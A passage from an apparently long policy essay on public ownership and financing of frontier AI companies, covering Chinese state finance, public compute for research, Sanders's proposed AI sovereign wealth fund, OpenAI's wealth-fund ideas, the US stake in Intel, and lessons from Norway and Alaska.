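| Too few users | Eases, but the company still has to win them | Mostly disappears if companies bring their customers |

If the allied partnership absorbed every frontier project among its members, it would also remove a pressure that Airbus for AI could not, because no company inside it would need to release a dangerous model early for fear that a rival would do so first. This would weaken the fourth premise's claim about pace, though competition with China might continue. But members would lose the variety of competing approaches that Goldstein and Salib value, and the safeguard of having several owners who can each refuse a government's demands.

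It is also the less likely of the two. American companies that expect to win the race have little reason to merge their research, and the US government has so far asked them only for voluntary controls. Allies might hesitate too, since the United States would hold most of the chips and could dominate decisions. A serious accident might change their minds, but the plans would have to exist beforehand.

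### Does Chinese state finance free developers from the market?

Sitaraman and Parek report that China's national and local governments have become an important source of venture capital for AI start-ups and own stakes in many of them. The state also has other ways to direct companies, and officials and business leaders often went to the same universities. Sitaraman and Parek think this combination has helped China build chips and data centres quickly and kept developers' interests close to those of national leaders.

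Chinese developers still need customers and private investors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public, and in 2024 several large companies cut their prices sharply to win users. State money has therefore given developers further aims to satisfy without replacing the market.

Those aims sometimes prevail over commercial ones. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the chatbots avoid subjects that many users might ask about. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. Serving its customers gave DeepSeek little reason to try Huawei's chips, but the officials wanted China to depend less on American chips and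 were willing to accept some delay.

Governments can also pay for computing capacity that no one uses. In China, many local governments supported new AI data centres because they wanted investment and prestige. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle. Much of it was in the wrong places or had the wrong equipment for what customers needed by then. Private investors can make the same mistake, but they have more reason to stop when the losses appear. This makes Europe's rule that gigafactories must find customers look wiser, even though the rule gives the market more influence over them.

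China is evidence against the strong claim that market demand inescapably determines the course of AI, because the Chinese state has changed what developers build and how fast. It is less encouraging for people who want democratic control, because Chinese voters cannot remove the officials who set the state's aims for AI. The United Arab Emirates also shows that a state can direct AI companies, but it offers no model of democratic control either, since members of the royal families invest in AI companies while running the agencies that regulate them.

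### What thousands of chips can do

Many useful projects need thousands of chips for a few weeks rather than millions all year. Lending 64 chips for a month to each of 400 research teams would cost about $37 million at $2 per chip per hour. Scientists in Britain have used their national computers for work on climate, nuclear energy and medicine.

Public machines are particularly valuable for independent testing. A government team that wants to know whether an open-weight model can help hackers can run it on public chips without asking its developer. For a closed model, the team still needs the company's permission or a law that requires access. A researcher who uses computing time donated by an AI company may hesitate to publish damaging results about that company, and the company can stop donating. Machines that a university or government owns do not create this conflict, which is a good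 reason to prefer them for testing over computing supplied by outside companies.

One shared machine can also serve many laboratories. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric hosts large open models and lets researchers use their own computers to examine or alter what happens inside the models. According to Tan and colleagues, it is one of the few research projects with public funding for inference. Many university departments together can make steady use of a very large model that one department could not afford to keep running for an occasional experiment.

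Specialised models have a more mixed record. Sweden's GPT-SW3 was a response to ChatGPT's poor performance in Nordic languages, and the Emirates' Falcon serves Arabic speakers. Commercial models have since improved in many smaller languages, so a public model whose only advantage is a neglected language may lose it within a few years. Openness about training data is a longer-lasting advantage. Because the Apertus team disclosed its training data, researchers can check whether the data included the questions in a test, and authors can check whether it included a particular book. Users of the leading commercial models cannot check either, and a model can offer this openness without being near the frontier.

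## What a public shareholding would and would not change

A government that cannot match the leading companies' spending could own part of those companies instead. The companies would keep their staff, chips and customers, and the public would receive some of the profit and perhaps some of the voting rights.

Owning shares gives less direct control than either regulating a company or running a laboratory. A regulator can give orders to every company in its territory if a law authorises those orders. The head of a public laboratory can decide what the staff work on. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, and the directors appoint the managers who run the company.

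If the public owns half of a laboratory and chooses half of its directors, those directors can block a release only if managers need the board's permission for it. Suppose the laboratory's new model helps cybercriminals, and the public's directors want to delay the release while the others want to sell the model now. A tied vote means the motion fails, so the model stays in the laboratory if the company's rules require the board to approve each release, but goes on sale if managers may release a model unless the board stops them.

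### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a very large public shareholding in June 2026. Under his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares, so a company with 100 million shares would give the government another 100 million. The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) notes that this would include Nvidia, Dell and Tesla. The payment in the headline should be $1,000 a year, not a month.

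The bill has four other main parts.

- A sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns, would hold the shares. A commission of seven would vote them. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party.
- The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.
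- Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else they do.
- Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing.

The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so a company could not satisfy the tax with non-voting shares alone. At Anthropic, one special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the vote. Two such shares could not both carry a majority, so it is unclear how the rule would work there. In an ordinary listed company, a holder of half the votes would usually win, since many small shareholders never vote. A company that paid too little tax would have to raise the fund's holding to 60 per cent.

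The separation rule would cut off Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory from the advertising profits that have paid for much of their work. Read literally, it would also stop Microsoft from keeping its shares in OpenAI. Developers would then depend more on outside investors and lenders, and that dependence is the premise of the capital argument.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

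### One owner, two competitors

In the two-company game, each company had a reason to release a dangerous model at once, whatever the other did. A fund that owned half of both companies would get $6 billion if both delayed release to fix the model, $5 billion if only one did and $4 billion if neither did. The fund would gain nothing when one of its companies took customers from the other, so it would want both to wait even if it cared only about money.

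But Sanders's bill might stop the fund from acting on this interest. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, how they compete. The clause protects customers, because an owner of half the industry could also profit by making every company raise its prices. A court might decide that the clause also covers a joint safety delay. Congress could prevent this by exempting safety measures.

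If the criminals' victims could not trace the harm to the companies, however, the fund would earn more from early release than from waiting. In that version of the game, each company earned $7 billion when both released early. Many of the victims would also be Americans with a claim on the fund, and they might give up some income to avoid the attacks if they knew about the danger.

### Smaller stakes

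In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a milder arrangement, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in "diversified, long-term assets" and could pay the returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI left open who would supply the initial money, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

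Gardels adds that Altman has elsewhere proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half after 27, so over a generation the tax could transfer as much as Sanders's bill.

The talks reported in July were about a much smaller stake. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (Irish Times, 2026) described early discussions about public ownership of 5 per cent of OpenAI. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give as much. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the possible donation at 1 to 5 per cent and reported that taxpayers would pay nothing. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion,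 a 5 per cent stake is worth about $43 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of the stake's value each year would give every American about $6 a year.

President Trump told reporters in June that the public could become "a partner" in AI companies. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

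The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9 per cent of its shares for $8.9 billion, using grants the company had won but not yet received. The government has no seat on the board and normally votes as the board recommends. It may vote against moves that would make it harder for Intel to meet the terms of the investment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

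The agreement also gives the government a way to influence Intel without voting. If Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip-manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share. At the early November price of about $55, that would cost the other shareholders roughly $8 billion, so the option discourages a sale but does not forbid it.

| | Who pays | Who votes the shares | What the public could block | Status in early December 2026 |
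|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Existing shareholders, whose share of the company halves | A seven-member commission | Decisions that need more than half the votes | Not law |
| OpenAI's fund | Undecided, though the reported talks were about donated shares | Not specified | Very little with 5 per cent | A proposal |
| Trump's idea | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Remarks only |
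| The Intel stake | Taxpayers, through grants | The Commerce Department, usually with the board | Moves that conflict with the terms of the investment | In force, with a lawsuit pending |

### What $1,000 a year would depend on

A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. An annual payout of 5 per cent of $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

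Most of this value would have to come from companies other than the best-known laboratories. Half of Anthropic at its November valuation and half of OpenAI at $852 billion would together be worth about $1.2 trillion, enough to pay each person about $170 a year. The rest would come largely from businesses such as Nvidia, which earn more when developers buy more chips.

The fund would also need cash to pay the public, because the bill would not let those payments force it to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends, but Roll Call reports that he acknowledged many of them were not profitable. Companies pay dividends to all their shareholders, so they would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $100 billion in July 2026, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. The fund would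 cover many richer companies too, but $700 billion is more than the $660 billion of capital expenditure that the largest cloud companies planned early in the year.

If the public demanded its full payment immediately, AI development could slow because the companies would have less money for chips. The public seems more likely to accept small payments now in the hope of larger ones later, since few AI developers pay dividends yet. It would then want the companies to grow.

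Voters would then share some of the interest in AI investment that the fifth premise of the capital argument attributes to governments. At present the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of shares, according to Gardels, so most people lose little directly when AI companies' share prices fall. If a safety rule cut the fund's value by 20 per cent, a family of four would lose about $800 a year. The family would know exactly how much it had lost, but nobody could show it the attack that the rule had prevented. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports Trump's view that Americans will like AI better if they benefit from its success, which he sees as an advantage of shareholding.

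### Norway and Alaska

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders presents two oil funds as models. One is Norway's, which he says is worth more than $2 trillion. The fund invests outside Norway and makes no payments to individuals. The government spends a small part of the fund's value each year through the ordinary budget.

The Norwegian state also owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but this has not made it a lenient regulator. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent and has charged them for carbon emissions since 1991. Yet it licenses new exploration, although most of the climate damage from its oil and gas comes from burning them abroad. Norway's record suggests that a public owner can impose high taxes and expensive safeguards but may be unwilling to produce less. Jobs in the industry probably explain this reluctance as much as the fund does.

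Alaska pays its residents a dividend, which was $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger payments. In 2020 about 58 per cent of voters rejected higher taxes on the state's largest oil fields.

The dispute over the dividend shows that a payment is hard to cut once people expect it. The vote on oil taxes is weaker evidence that a dividend makes people protect the industry behind it, because oil companies spent heavily against the measure and many Alaskans depend on the industry for work. The dividend also comes from the fund's investments around the world, so higher taxes would not have threatened the next payment.

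Sanders's fund would begin with only AI companies' shares, so its payout would depend on the industry much more than a diversified fund's would. If those companies lost half their value, the payout would halve too. A diversified fund with a tenth of its money in AI would lose only 5 per cent. OpenAI's proposal is better than Sanders's in this respect, though its fund would be less able to influence what the companies do.

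### Separating the votes from the money

The bill is meant to keep the commission from chasing returns. Its goals include "financial solvency" but not high profit, and nobody could sue the fund's directors for putting public safety ahead of shareholders' interests. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could therefore support an unpopular delay more easily than an elected politician could.

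Reason objects that companies acting against their own financial interests could not remain profitable, so the fund would fail. This overstates the problem, because a company can give up some profit and stay solvent. But commissioners who ignored the payout would still face pressure from Congress, which supplies the lists of candidates and could change their goals. Protecting them from that pressure would also make them less accountable to the public.

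Non-voting shares would stop officials from using the shares to favour a company or interfere with its models, but the public would have no influence over the company through its shareholding. Citizens would still receive the payments, so they would still have a financial reason to vote against politicians who wanted to slow AI.

The opposite arrangement gives the public influence without a payout. A government can hold a "golden share", which lets it veto certain decisions but need not entitle it to much of the profit. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from the Abdul for Senate campaign, would require the public to appoint or elect a majority of directors at frontier AI companies, whoever owned the shares. The plan also favours a public dividend, but a government could adopt the board rule alone. Voters would then have no dividend to protect, though AI jobs and tax revenue would still matter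 to them.

Limiting the payout could also help. If the fund paid each person $300 a year and saved the rest, it would need about $102 billion a year. Its value could fall from $7 trillion to about $2 trillion before it had to spend more than 5 per cent a year. It could invest the savings outside AI and depend less on the industry over time. But the Alaskan experience suggests that politicians would be tempted to promise more.

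### Regulating what the state owns

In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot remain neutral towards companies it partly owns. DeHaven points out that it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them. This objection is separate from the fear that state control of AI would endanger liberty, and it applies even to a government that respects its critics. DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

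The conflict can make regulators too lenient. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. If half of the AI companies' shares are worth $7 trillion, a rule that lowers their value by 2 per cent costs the public fund $140 billion. A finance minister would notice that loss even if the rule were worth the cost. The government already has a similar interest through its share of the revenue from H200 chip sales to China.

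A government can also use its other powers to get shares. *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (TechSpot) reports that Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the 2025 deal that gave the government its stake. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers about the pressure on Intel to accept, and reports that a judge will hear the case on 10 December. The shares have since risen far above what the government paid, but *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that their value fell from about $61 billion in June to $24 billion in early November. An official who had recommended a rule just before that fall might have had trouble convincing anyone that the rule had not caused it.

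Norway's high taxes show that a government can regulate a company it partly owns. It helps if the regulator answers to a different minister from the one who manages the shares, and if both publish their decisions. The bill would make the commission disclose its votes every quarter. But the commission would sit within the Treasury, which also collects taxes from the companies.

### Whether investors would supply new money

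Investors who expect a transfer of shares may invest less before it happens, as with any expected tax. The $200 million revenue threshold would matter most to new companies. Suppose an investor can pay $100 million for a stake in a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of making the stake worth $1.6 billion, and will otherwise fail. The stake is worth $160 million on average. If success takes the company past the threshold, the tax halves the value of the winning stake. The average falls to $80 million, which is less than the price of the stake, so the investor does not buy it.

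Large companies would have trouble too, because they would have to keep giving shares to the fund after the initial transfer. Under the bill, a company would have to match every later issue of shares, including shares for its staff, with an equal number for the fund, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the tax as "one-time." Anthropic's $93.5 billion offering in November would have required it to give the fund another $93.5 billion of shares.

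The existing private owners would pay for this rule. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund owns half. The company sells $10 billion of new shares and gives the fund an equal number. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund has $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the original private owners have $45 billion, down from $50 billion. The original owners would gain from the sale only if it paid for a project worth more than $20 billion, twice what the company raised.

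The bill would tax new shares but not new debt, which would encourage companies to borrow. Debt makes a delay riskier, so the rule could make it harder for the commission to persuade the other directors to wait.
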